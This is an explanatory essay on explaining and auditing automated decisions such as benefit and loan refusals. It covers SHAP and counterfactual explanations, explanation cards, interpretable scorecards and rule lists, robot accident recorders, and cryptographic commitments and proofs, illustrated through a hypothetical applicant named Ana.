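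A limit on a tree's depth helps only if the limit is low. The proof for trees with at most K questions in a row uses a sample large enough to reach all 2ᴷ possible end points. A tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 of them. Rotterdam's 500 trees of up to nine questions each could be equivalent to a single tree thousands of questions deep, and no realistic sample would be large enough for that.

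Office B's models are too simple for the negative result to apply. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP values are informative about functions that are constant within each cell of a known grid, and each of Office B's models has just four such cells. Ana's SHAP values rule out some models, such as one with an average score of 0.6, but she cannot tell from them whether waiting would help. As the researchers warn, an explanation must be informative to be useful, but that is not enough.

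The theorems are also strict in ways that make real explanations look worse than they are. They assume continuous data, whereas welfare files contain many yes-or-no entries that people share. They also count every function that the explanation does not rule out with certainty, however unlikely anyone is to build it. An applicant may be right to guess that a bank's model behaves smoothly. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning to future work, and they accept that explanations are useful for finding bugs and exploring data. They object to relying on explanations in high-risk decisions, where a person may act on a guess that the explanation does not support.

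### Explanation cards

In October 2026, several of the same researchers proposed, as a remedy, that operators state which conclusions a person can safely draw from an explanation (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*).

In one hypothetical case, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank advises her to increase her balance to $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that the advice will still apply when she is two years older and earns more. She probably also assumes that a balance above $14,000 would be at least as good.

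Either assumption can be false. Günther and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict from US census data whether a person has a high income. The model gave the desired result at the suggested number of working hours, but not for someone who worked more.

An explanation card adds three kinds of information to a counterfactual:

- **Monotonicity:** whether going further than the advice is also safe.
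- **Stability of the counterfactual:** how much the person's other data can change before the advice may stop working.
- **Stability around the input:** which similar people would get the same decision and the same advice.

Their sample card is for a loan applicant without savings and uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card's advice is to save 100 Deutschmarks. This holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Changes in housing or other loans do not affect the advice, but a change of job might.

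A card can also reveal odd behaviour. In a second example, the advice for getting a high-income prediction is to earn a master's degree and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. The prediction is guaranteed only if the person's education does not go beyond a master's degree.

The researchers proved that, for continuous functions, a counterfactual is informative if it has either kind of stability and uninformative if it has neither. Monotonicity alone does not make a counterfactual informative.

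The card for SHAP is more technical. In its example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease, and the card compares the patient with the 50 most similar patients. For each input, it shows the SHAP values alongside the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when only that input varies. It shows both because a plot of SHAP values can mislead. In one case, the SHAP values for age were higher for older patients, but the patient's predicted risk fell when the researchers increased age alone.

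The same check would distinguish Office B's two models. In the first, longer residence lowers the score by 0.3 for applicants with high savings and by 0.1 for the rest. In the second, it lowers the score by 0.45 for applicants with high savings but raises it by 0.35 for the rest. A card with these figures would let Ana work out whether waiting could help her.

Cards are an improvement for anyone deciding what to do next, but the evidence for them is still limited. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested them with users. Both of their counterfactual cards come from single decision trees, where the stable region can be read off one branch. Finding such a region would take much more work for a large collection of trees or a neural network. Cards also require the operator to disclose more about the model, which weakens the argument that post-hoc explanations protect trade secrets.

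The mathematical standard for the SHAP guarantee is also low. For someone with a score of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, an explanation would count as informative even if the SHAP values of similar people could vary by a total of 0.8. This person could conclude only that similar people score at least 0.1. A card therefore has to state how wide its guarantees are.

Ana would learn from an ideal Office B card that her claim would be accepted if her savings were €10,000 or less, however long she had lived in the country, and that longer residence alone would not be enough. But nobody could discover the exception for injury compensation just by varying the model's inputs, because the model has no input for it.

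### Ranking the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, compared ten methods with the duties in the AI Act. They graded each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties and used a legal expert's reading of the Act to decide which properties each duty requires. For Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, they required a method to:

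- include only inputs that influenced the result;
- leave out no input that did;
- give similar explanations in similar cases;
- keep the explanation short;
- resist manipulation, which they counted at half weight.

They averaged the grades within three groups (faithfulness, robustness and complexity) and then averaged the groups. SHAP came first for Article 86 with 0.80 out of 1, followed by anchors with 0.68. DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals, gets about 0.67 by the same formula. It loses points mainly because repeated runs can produce different answers.

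SHAP also ranked first for technical documentation and for the information that suppliers must give to the organisations using their systems. The leading methods stayed in the same order when Sovrano and colleagues raised or lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2.

The grades are less certain than their decimal places make them look. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers revised them after reading the literature. The researchers describe the results as a guide to promising methods and warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

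The ranking also doesn't assess whether the recipient can draw a sound conclusion from the explanation. SHAP got full marks for faithfulness because it credits the inputs that contribute to a score. But Günther and colleagues point out that an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still uninformative, as in the extreme case of an "explanation" that only repeats the score. SHAP's grade of 4 out of 5 for stability also looks too high for some models. In the heart-disease data, SHAP values for age in a random forest had opposite signs for patients of almost the same age.

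Explanation cards could supply some of what the ranking leaves out. Günther and colleagues suggest that a system's supplier include them in the information it must provide under Article 13 of the AI Act. A bank or benefits office could then use the cards to write the explanations it must give individuals under Article 86.

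## Use only models a person can read

Explanation cards make an explanation safer by disclosing more about the model behind it. If the model is small enough, the operator could publish all of it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks operators should do this for all high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail, parole and loans.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) points out that an explanation that matched a model in every case would be a copy of it, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the people affected can't tell whether theirs is. This objection doesn't apply to counterfactuals, which can be true, as Office B's is. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because they don't help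 anyone combine a black box's result with facts outside the database, and because what counts as the smallest change may differ from person to person.

Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of these facts, more than half of the forms will contain an error. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is, and a judge who cannot see how it works may not realise this.

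### Scorecards, rule lists and additive models

A scorecard adds up whole-number points. Rudin includes one that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. It adds up to two points for the number of prior arrests, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts one for being 40 or over. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50% and 4 means 95.3%. A person can add up the points by hand, but a computer used past cases to choose which facts count and how many points each gets.

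A rule list is a series of if-then statements, of which the first that fits decides the case. This one predicts arrest within two years:

```
If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
Otherwise, if aged 21 to 23 with 2 or 3 prior offences, predict arrest.
Otherwise, if there are more than 3 prior offences, predict arrest.
Otherwise, predict no arrest.
```

A program called CORELS found it by solving this problem:

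minimise (share of past cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

The number λ sets the minimum share of past cases that adding a rule must correct. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so corrects at least 1% of them.

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Here b is a starting value, and each f is a curve that anyone can plot and read. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as heat maps. Office B's formula is a tiny model of this kind, with one term for savings, one for residence and one for the two together.

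### Office B's points card

Multiplying Office B's formula by ten turns it into a card:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Every applicant starts with | 2 |
| Savings over €10,000 | +4 |
| Resident for less than 24 months | +1 |
| Both of the above | +2 more |
| **Refuse if the total is more than** | **5** |

Ana has 2 + 4 + 1 + 2 = 9 points. The card lists the extra points for the combination of savings and residence on their own. Her SHAP values split those points between the two features, so she could not tell from them that the combination mattered.

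Ana can also read the threshold on the card and work out the total for every other kind of applicant. Someone with only high savings has 6 points, someone with only short residence has 3, and someone with neither has 2. She can see that waiting ten months would bring her down to 6, which is still too many. The replacement model that gave her the same SHAP values would have a visibly different card, starting at 5, subtracting 0.5 for high savings and 3.5 for short residence, and adding 8 for having both.

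Residence never changes a decision under Office B's original model, so its card reduces to one rule: refuse anyone with savings over €10,000 and accept everyone else. The EU court rejected complex formulas as explanations, but most people could follow this rule.

### How much accuracy does readability cost?

Rudin argues that, contrary to what many developers assume, a readable model can predict as well as an unreadable one, at least for tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a meaningful fact such as age or income.

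She reports that the three-rule list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms on criminal records from Broward County, Florida. The list uses only age, sex and prior offences.

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared methods on data that the US credit-scoring company FICO had released for a competition. The models used 23 facts about each person's credit history to predict whether they would default.

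| Model | Readable? | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model in two layers | Yes | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 73.1% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | No | 72.7% |
| Boosted trees | No | 72.3% |
| Neural network with eight layers | No | 72.2% |
| Single decision tree with seven end points | Yes | about 72% |
| Random forest | No | 69.7% |

Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so most of these differences mean little. FICO had asked competitors to build a black-box model and then explain it, and a readable additive model won one of the prizes. Still, every model in the table was wrong about more than a quarter of the borrowers.

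Readability can even improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to interpret the results and correct the data improved accuracy more.

Recent results are less favourable to readable models. Tabular foundation models, large neural networks trained in advance on many artificial tables, now outperform boosted trees, which were a strong baseline in the older comparisons. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) ranks models on 51 datasets by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A lead of 400 points means that a model should win ten comparisons for each one it loses. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a rating of 1,866 for the company's new foundation model and 1,404 for the best boosted trees. The company's TabArena tables include no scorecard, rule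 list or additive model, and Elo counts wins without measuring their size. But a readable model that only matches boosted trees probably now predicts less accurately than the best opaque models.

Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested an additive model with pairs on 300 datasets. It ranked 7th of 32 methods at sorting cases into classes and 11th of 29 at predicting quantities. They also trained the model without a region of the data and then tested it on that region, to see how it might perform if, for example, an office started to receive a new kind of applicant. On 18 of 22 datasets, its performance fell less than that of a leading boosted-tree program.

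However, the model has terms for every pair of inputs, and a version without pairs did worse. The 23 inputs in the FICO data would make 253 pairs. A person could look up any one of them, but few people could keep them all in mind.

Other researchers combine a foundation model with a simple final step. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes a method that fits a separate weighted sum for each new case. On average, its performance was within 1.1 percentage points of a foundation model's. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a method that predicts a weighted average of past outcomes. Its accuracy was within 0.2% of a foundation model's on 55 datasets. In both systems, an opaque network still determines which past cases count as similar. Under the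 first, Ana would get her own formula, which she could check, but Office B could not have published it before she applied.

Averages also hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Logistic regression came within 0.04 of boosted trees on three of seven datasets, but scored more than 0.4 lower on three others. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models do badly when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs.

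An office cannot easily predict which readable method will suit its data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 such methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions. The office would have to try several and compare them with an opaque model.

The claim is weakest for images and language, where a pixel or word means little by itself. Rudin describes neural networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with stored examples, such as a typical sparrow's head. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. But a viewer can see only which parts matched, not how the network measured their similarity.

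Rudin concedes in AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026) that nobody knows how to make large language models interpretable, or even what that would mean. She accepts black boxes where a person can check and correct the output, for example when a program outlines organs in a medical scan. The lack of interpretable language models matters to a benefits office when the evidence is a doctor's letter. A person or an opaque program has to turn the letter into an entry in the file, and a points card shows only what happens after that.

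### Why so many models fit the same data

If two borrowers have identical records but one repays and the other defaults, no model that uses only those records can predict both outcomes correctly. A complicated model can memorise chance outcomes in past data, but this does not help it predict what new applicants will do. Very different models can therefore reach about the same accuracy.

The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing. The Rashomon set contains all the models that are nearly as good as the best one:

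{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

F is the type of model under consideration, L measures error, f* is the best model and ε is the tolerance.

The models in such a set can rely on different inputs. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one input at a time in the FICO data to see how much worse each model became. Scrambling an outside agency's risk estimate raised the error measure by 18% for boosted trees but by only 2% for logistic regression. Scrambling the proportion of available credit in use raised it by 23% for logistic regression but did not raise it for the two-layer additive model.

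Supporters of readable models use this variety to argue that a good simple model probably exists. If every complicated model has a simple one that behaves almost identically, and the good models are numerous and varied enough, some of those simple models must be good too. By this argument, a good readable model is likely for noisy outcomes such as loan default or reoffending. The argument fails if the outcome follows a complicated rule without noise, because then few models fit well.

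This also explains why it is harder for a simple model to imitate a black box than to replace it. The black box's outputs contain no noise, so an imitation has to reproduce every variation in them, while a simple model fitted to the real outcomes does not.

Newer programs can list the whole set for some simple types of model. One of them, TreeFARMS, finds every small decision tree that is nearly as accurate as the best. The office can then choose the tree that treats groups most equally, or one in which more debt never lowers the estimated risk. Different trees may give the same person different results, which could be grounds for that person to appeal.

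Rudin's 2018 paper proposed two possible laws. The stricter one would ban a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performed equally well. The milder one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

The milder law looks easier to apply, because the stricter one depends on the phrase "equally well", which has no agreed meaning. A gap of 1.1 percentage points would mean 1,100 more errors in 100,000 decisions, and someone would have to decide whether readability is worth that. Companies would resist either law, since, as Rudin admits, it is hard to make money from a model anyone can copy. She thinks COMPAS might be readable if its owner published it.

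### A learned rule is not a legal rule

Office B's one-line rule, "refuse anyone with savings over €10,000", looks much like the law that Office A's program runs. Both are explicit logic, and a machine can derive a refusal from either. But they differ on every condition:

| | The law | Office B's card |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Must be under €1,500 a month | Not considered |
| Residence | At least 12 months | One or three extra points if under 24 months |
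| Savings over €10,000 | Exclude the applicant, unless they are compensation for an injury | Four extra points, whatever their source |

The law gives a reason for refusing Ana if its conditions are met. Office B's rule reflects only that, in past cases, high savings tended to go with whatever outcome the model learned to predict. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents an additive model built from learned rules, warns that such rules may reflect bias or how the data were produced, and that nobody should treat them as causal thresholds without expert checks.

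Rare exceptions are especially likely to be left out. Suppose compensation had decided one past claim in 200, and Office B had recorded it. With λ at 0.01, a program like CORELS would still omit the exception, because adding it would correct only 0.5% of the cases, less than the 1% needed to justify another rule. A model can therefore be 99.5% accurate and still be wrong about everyone the exception protects, even though the law applies to them however few they are.

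The rule list for reoffending has a similar problem. It predicts that a 19-year-old man with no prior offences will be arrested. That may be a real pattern in the Florida data, but a court would need a legal basis for using his age and sex against him. His lawyer can at least read the rule and object to it.

Sometimes the law requires a prediction. A lender, for example, has to judge whether an applicant is likely to repay, and can properly base that judgment on a learned scorecard that uses only facts the law allows. Entitlement to income support doesn't require a prediction, because it depends on whether Ana meets the conditions.

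A published card would still help her. Because it is complete, she or an adviser could compare it with the law and see that the card has no line for compensation. She could then argue that Office B never applied the rule that decides her claim.

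## Keep records that others can check

Proof trees, agents' reasons and points cards all reach the public through the operator. If Office B publishes one card and uses another, Ana cannot tell. Some researchers therefore care more about records than about a system's own account of itself. They want operators to create a record at the time of each decision, so that an investigator, a court or the public can check it later without relying on the operator's word. They propose that robots carry a recorder like the one in an aircraft, and that offices use cryptographic tools, which can show that an office applied one fixed rule to everyone even if the rule stays secret.

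### The ethical black box

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an ethical black box, a secure recorder of its sensor data, actions and control decisions. To show why it is needed, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, imagine that Rose, an elderly woman, falls at home and her care robot wanders about without calling for help. Without a recorder, her family depends on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why the robot didn't call, and the manufacturer may not know.

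Charisi, Dennis and colleagues wrote in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) that it is crucial to record the internal states of the component that applies a robot's ethical rules. An investigator could then find out both what the robot did and why it made a wrong decision.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, drafted an open standard for robots that interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. It holds three types of record:

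- One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the person responsible for it.
- One record gives the number of stored entries and the times of the oldest and newest.
- All the other records describe the robot's operation.

By default, the recorder saves motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera image every ten. It also saves user commands as they occur. Once the memory is full, each new record overwrites the oldest. Aircraft recorders work the same way and typically keep the last 17 to 25 hours, while a car's recorder may keep only 30 seconds.

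The draft includes a sample record for a small wheeled robot. It contains the time, the battery level, the angles of both wheels, the readings of eight infrared sensors and a decision code with the reason "obstacle detected". Two neighbouring sensors read 0.23 and 0.15 while the other six read 0.05, which fits an obstacle on one side. An investigator can therefore compare the robot's stated reason with its sensor readings at that moment.

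However, the draft makes every field for sensors, motors and decisions optional, so a recorder that stored little more than the time would comply. Each record also ends with a checksum, a short code calculated from the record's contents using a non-cryptographic method that the draft specifies. The checksum can reveal accidental damage, but a manufacturer who altered a record could calculate a new checksum.

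### From a log to a cause

Accident investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues recommend a method called why-because analysis for accidents involving robots. Investigators list the relevant facts, including things that should have happened but did not, and connect them in a diagram of causes. They test each connection by asking whether the effect would have happened without the cause.

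In Rose's case, the log shows that the robot repeatedly lost its connection to the hub that links the devices in her home. It also contains faulty camera data and the robot's spoken requests for help with the connection, but no sign that the robot detected her fall. Interviews added facts that the robot could not have recorded. Rose had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, and a cleaner regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, which had probably damaged its sensors.

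The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm. Even if it had heard Rose or detected her fall, it could not have called anyone without the hub. They recommend a backup connection through the mobile phone network.

### A staged accident with an exoskeleton

The researchers invented both Rose's accident and the evidence, so her case illustrates the method but does not test it. In February 2024 a team staged an accident with real equipment and had two investigators work out what had happened. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports the result.

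The exoskeleton was a powered frame that helped its wearer lift heavy objects. One volunteer played Paul, the warehouse worker who wore it. Others played his supervisor Mike, a second supervisor, a senior manager and a paramedic, and another participant represented the manufacturer. Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the full story in advance, and the investigators knew only the type of robot involved.

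In the story, Paul and Mike argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Paul ignores advice to take a break and keeps lifting boxes without a supervisor. A box falls on his face and knocks him out. The investigators inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and then examined the log, which held 12 values for each second.

| Event | Witness accounts | Log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike's fall | Mike said Paul had used the exoskeleton's strength to push him. Paul denied it. | No arm movement by the exoskeleton, but the muscle-sensor data were missing | Paul might not have pushed Mike (low confidence) |
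| Paul's accident | Paul said the exoskeleton had stopped responding. The manager thought Paul was upset and might have made a wrong movement. | All values fell to zero | The exoskeleton lost power (high confidence) |

The log was most valuable in the second case, where it supported an injured worker whose manager suspected him of causing the accident. The finding was correct, because the team had planned the power cut.

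But the zeros alone would not have proved this, because they could also have meant that the recorder had failed. The team therefore recommends adding a regular "heartbeat" signal to show that the robot is switched on and working. In this case, other evidence supported the same conclusion. Paul said the device had stopped responding, and the paramedic could not move Paul's arm because the device was too stiff.

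The muscle data were missing because of an unplanned fault. This limited what the investigators could conclude about the scuffle, since the muscle sensors would have recorded Paul's own effort.

The investigators found the log hard to interpret and wanted software that could plot or replay it. They also thought they should have read it before the interviews, so that they could have asked more specific questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened.

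This was a single staged accident, and no comparison team investigated it without the log. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had also co-written the 2020 proposal for investigating robot accidents. The exercise shows that a log can settle a disputed fact, but not how often it would.

An injured person may have trouble using such evidence. Aviation investigators collect information to improve safety, and others are not allowed to use it to punish anyone or bring legal claims, which encourages witnesses to speak openly. If robot investigations followed the same rule, someone in Paul's position would need a separate right to the log to claim compensation.

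### IEEE 7001 and its levels

The transparency standard IEEE 7001 treats lawyers and expert witnesses as a group with needs of their own. The engineering association IEEE approved it in December 2021. It sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of its five groups, and an assessor checks whether the feature required for a level is present. Winfield and colleagues gave these shortened definitions for robots, based on the draft of July 2021:

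| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual describing the robot's behaviour | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive guide or simulation | A timestamped log of sensor data, commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
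| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if …?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

For investigators, each level includes the ones below it. For users, a designer can choose one feature without the others.

The standard's developers applied it to RoboTED, an imaginary teddy bear with cameras, a chatbot and an internet connection. RoboTED reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because it comes with a manual and an online visual guide. It reaches level 1 for the general public because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes up. It reaches level 2 for both safety certifiers, who can see how the manufacturer tested it, and lawyers, who can read an assessment of its ethical risks. It also reaches level 2 for accident investigators, but only because the ethical risk assessment had recommended adding a data recorder.

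The separate grades are useful because they show what is missing. If RoboTED frightened a child, an investigator could find out what it heard and how it moved, but its log would not have to contain its decisions or the reasons for them.

Saying only that a product "complies" would hide this, because a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, and a user manual could be enough for that. The standard requires honest information, but having a "why" button does not show that its answers are true, so an assessor would have to compare them with the log.

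### What the law makes operators record

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, suppliers and the organisations using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. For systems that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for benefits, these duties start on 2 December 2027.

The Act specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. For other systems, the logs must help people to spot risks and monitor the system, but the Act does not expressly require them to record a reason for each decision. Six months is also a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a dispute. CK's case over a mobile phone contract lasted more than five years.

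Recorders are more common in road vehicles. IEEE published its first standard for them in 2004 and revised it in 2021. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires a record of when the system was switched on or off and when it prompted the driver to take over. The record helps establish whether the driver or the system was in control before a crash, but not why the software steered as it did.

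### Sealing a rule before using it

A benefits office could keep a detailed log and still rewrite it after a complaint. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll and colleagues propose preventing this with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope that anyone can hold but nobody can see into. A simple version has these steps:

1. The office takes a digital file m, such as the program that contains its rule, and chooses a long random number k, called the opening key.
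2. It computes a short code c = H(k, m). H is a public function for which nobody knows a practical way to work backwards or to find a second input with the same result.
3. It publishes c, for example in an official journal, and keeps k and m secret.
4. If a court later orders it to reveal the file, it hands over k and m. The court computes H(k, m) and checks that the result is c.

The office cannot replace the file later, because a different file would not match c. The random number also stops people from checking guesses about what is inside. Without it, a neighbour who suspected that Ana had €12,000 in savings could compute the code for a file with that figure and see whether it matched. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a proof system for language models, also adds random numbers to its commitments so that an auditor cannot confirm a guess about part of the model.

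Commitments would help with a problem that has occurred in American elections. Voting software often needs official certification before use, but in many places officials have installed newer, uncertified versions. If the certifier had published a commitment to the approved program, an election office would have to show that the program it ran was the approved one.

An office that has made a commitment can still refuse to open it, lose the key, or claim to have lost it. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could then assume the worst about the contents, as American courts may do when someone destroys evidence.

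### Proving that the rule, the file and the decision match

With commitments alone, the public has to wait for a court to open them, but a zero-knowledge proof allows an earlier check. The office publishes three commitments for each case: A to its rule, B to the person's file and C to the decision. It then proves that applying the rule in A to the file in B gives the decision in C, without revealing the rule, the file or the decision. If A is the same in every case, everyone can see that the office used the same rule.

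Many recent systems build such proofs from a method called sumcheck, which *zkComposer* explains. It lets an auditor check a long sum without adding up all the terms. Office B's points card is small enough to show how it works. The points for an applicant are

h(S, R) = 2 + 4S + R + 2SR

The four kinds of applicant have 2, 6, 3 and 9 points, which add up to 20. Suppose the office has committed to h and wants to prove this total:

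1. The office adds up the points for both values of R but leaves S open. It sends the result, q₁(z) = h(z, 0) + h(z, 1) = 5 + 10z.
2. The auditor checks that q₁(0) + q₁(1) = 5 + 15 = 20. She then picks a random number, say 3, and computes q₁(3) = 35.
3. The office sets S to 3 and leaves R open. It sends q₂(z) = h(3, z) = 14 + 7z.
4. The auditor checks that q₂(0) + q₂(1) = 14 + 21 = 35. She picks another random number, say 5, and computes q₂(5) = 49.
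5. The office uses its commitment to prove that h(3, 5) really is 49.

If the office claimed a total of 21, it would have to send a false formula in step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula would almost certainly give the wrong value at the auditor's random number. The office would then need another false formula in step 3, and the last check would expose the false claim unless the office was extremely lucky. Real systems choose random numbers from such a large range that the chance of this is negligible.

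The messages in this small example reveal a good deal about the card. Real systems hide this information with random masks. They can also handle neural networks, because most of a network's calculation is long sums. The proof works back from the output to the input, one layer at a time.

### A lottery that outsiders can check

Kroll and colleagues apply their method to the US diversity visa lottery, which selects up to 50,000 immigrants a year from countries that send relatively few. Some applicants suspect that the government favours certain people. Winners may face reprisals at home from anyone who thinks they secretly helped the United States. In the lottery for 2012, programming errors and poor management led the State Department to announce incorrect results.

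Publishing the program would not settle such doubts. The program takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody can repeat a draw and get the same winners. The department also cannot publish the list of applicants without invading their privacy.

The proposed lottery would derive all its random choices from one starting number, called a seed. The seed would combine numbers from several sources, such as a public draw and the applicants, to stop the department from choosing one that favours particular people. The department would publish commitments to its program and the applications, and a proof that they produce the announced result.

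The proof shows that the draw treated the sealed list correctly, but not that everyone on the list was a real applicant. The department could still add invented applicants and give their places to people it favoured. Kroll and colleagues note that ruling this out is harder and point to methods from secure electronic voting.

### How far the proofs reach learned models

The method works for a learned model if the operator commits to the finished model. If Office B retrained its model every month, each version would have a new commitment, and the public could see when the rule had changed.

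Scaramuzza and colleagues produced a proof for a small credit model in less than a second, so computing time should not prevent proofs for a rule as short as Ana's. Proofs for large language models used to be barely practical. According to *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025), earlier general-purpose tools could take hundreds of hours to prove one output of a model with 7 billion parameters.

Their own system handles every model in a standard industry test set. It breaks each model down into basic operations, proves them separately and merges many of the proofs into one. Like other such systems, it replaces the model's usual arithmetic with a slightly less precise kind that suits the proofs. They also tried it on a 7-billion-parameter language model, but with an input of only one token, so the test gives little indication of how much computation a doctor's letter would need.

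*zkComposer* divides a model's calculation into parts and proves them at the same time. This made proofs for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, up to 6.84 times faster. Even so, the 64-token proof that used to take 148 seconds would still take more than 20. Memory is another obstacle, since the older system needed about 240 gigabytes for 64 tokens and 532 for 256.

*Beyond Training*, a review of tools for overseeing AI, therefore rates such proofs as still needing research and development. It says their cost for the largest models is orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. For now, they are realistic for credit scores and benefits rules, but not for checking everything a chatbot tells a claimant.

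### A valid proof of a wrong refusal

Suppose Office A adopts the whole method. It publishes a commitment to its program before Ana applies. When it refuses her, it publishes commitments to her file and the decision, along with a proof that the program produces that decision from her file. The proof is valid, because the program refuses anyone with €12,000 in savings and no recorded compensation. Ana knows that the office treated her like everyone else, but she is still entitled to the money.

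Office B can produce an equally valid proof for a model that does not follow the law. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) similarly objects that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory results, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. Rotterdam could have proved that it scored every welfare recipient with the same model, and the model would still have reflected the city's earlier investigations.

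The sealed records would help Ana if she went to court, because Office A could not change her file or its program after she complained without being detected. Once a judge ordered it to open the commitments, she could show that the program contained an exception for compensation and that her file had no entry about it. At Office B, the judge would see that the model had no such exception.

The office could prove more than consistency. Kroll and colleagues point out that a proof can cover a property of the rule, for example that a credit score would be the same if the applicant's sex were different. A regulator could demand proof that the rule never excludes an applicant because of savings that the file records as compensation for an injury. Office A could provide this proof, unlike Office B. The regulator would have to know about the exception to ask for the proof, however, and the proof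 would not add the missing fact to Ana's file.

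## Does putting a law into logic change what it says?

Office A can prove that it ran the program it had committed to, but it cannot prove in the same way that the program matches the law, because a person first had to translate the law into rules. Supporters of written rules believe careful translators can preserve a statute's effect, or at least make their choices openly. Critics think translators always settle questions that the law had left to be decided later.

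### Words with unsettled edges

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Harvard University's *Legal Theory* quotes Hart as saying that a word like "vehicle" has a "core of settled meaning" and around it a "penumbra of debatable cases".

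Hart later called this feature of language open texture. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, he gives two reasons why lawmakers cannot get rid of it. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. For example, people who ban vehicles to keep a park quiet have chosen quiet over cars, but they have not yet chosen between quiet and children with electric toy cars, because nobody has raised the question. Guidelines on interpretation reduce the doubt but cannot remove it, since they also consist of general words.

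One response is to fix the meaning of a word once and for all, by picking some features of the plain cases and treating them as a complete definition. Hart thought this a mistake. It makes the law more predictable, but it settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". A programmer who has to define a vehicle does much the same:

```
vehicle(X) :- wheels(X, N), N >= 2, motor(X).
```

This line lets in a horse-drawn carriage and keeps out an electric wheelchair, whether or not the programmer thought of either.

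Parts of the rule for Ana's benefit are also open to interpretation. "More than €10,000 in savings" leaves little room for doubt, but "compensation for an injury" might or might not include a payment from a private accident policy, or interest earned on the compensation in the bank. Even "income under €1,500 a month" is unclear for someone who earns €3,000 in one month and nothing in the next. Office A's program must include an answer to each of these questions before the first such applicant applies.

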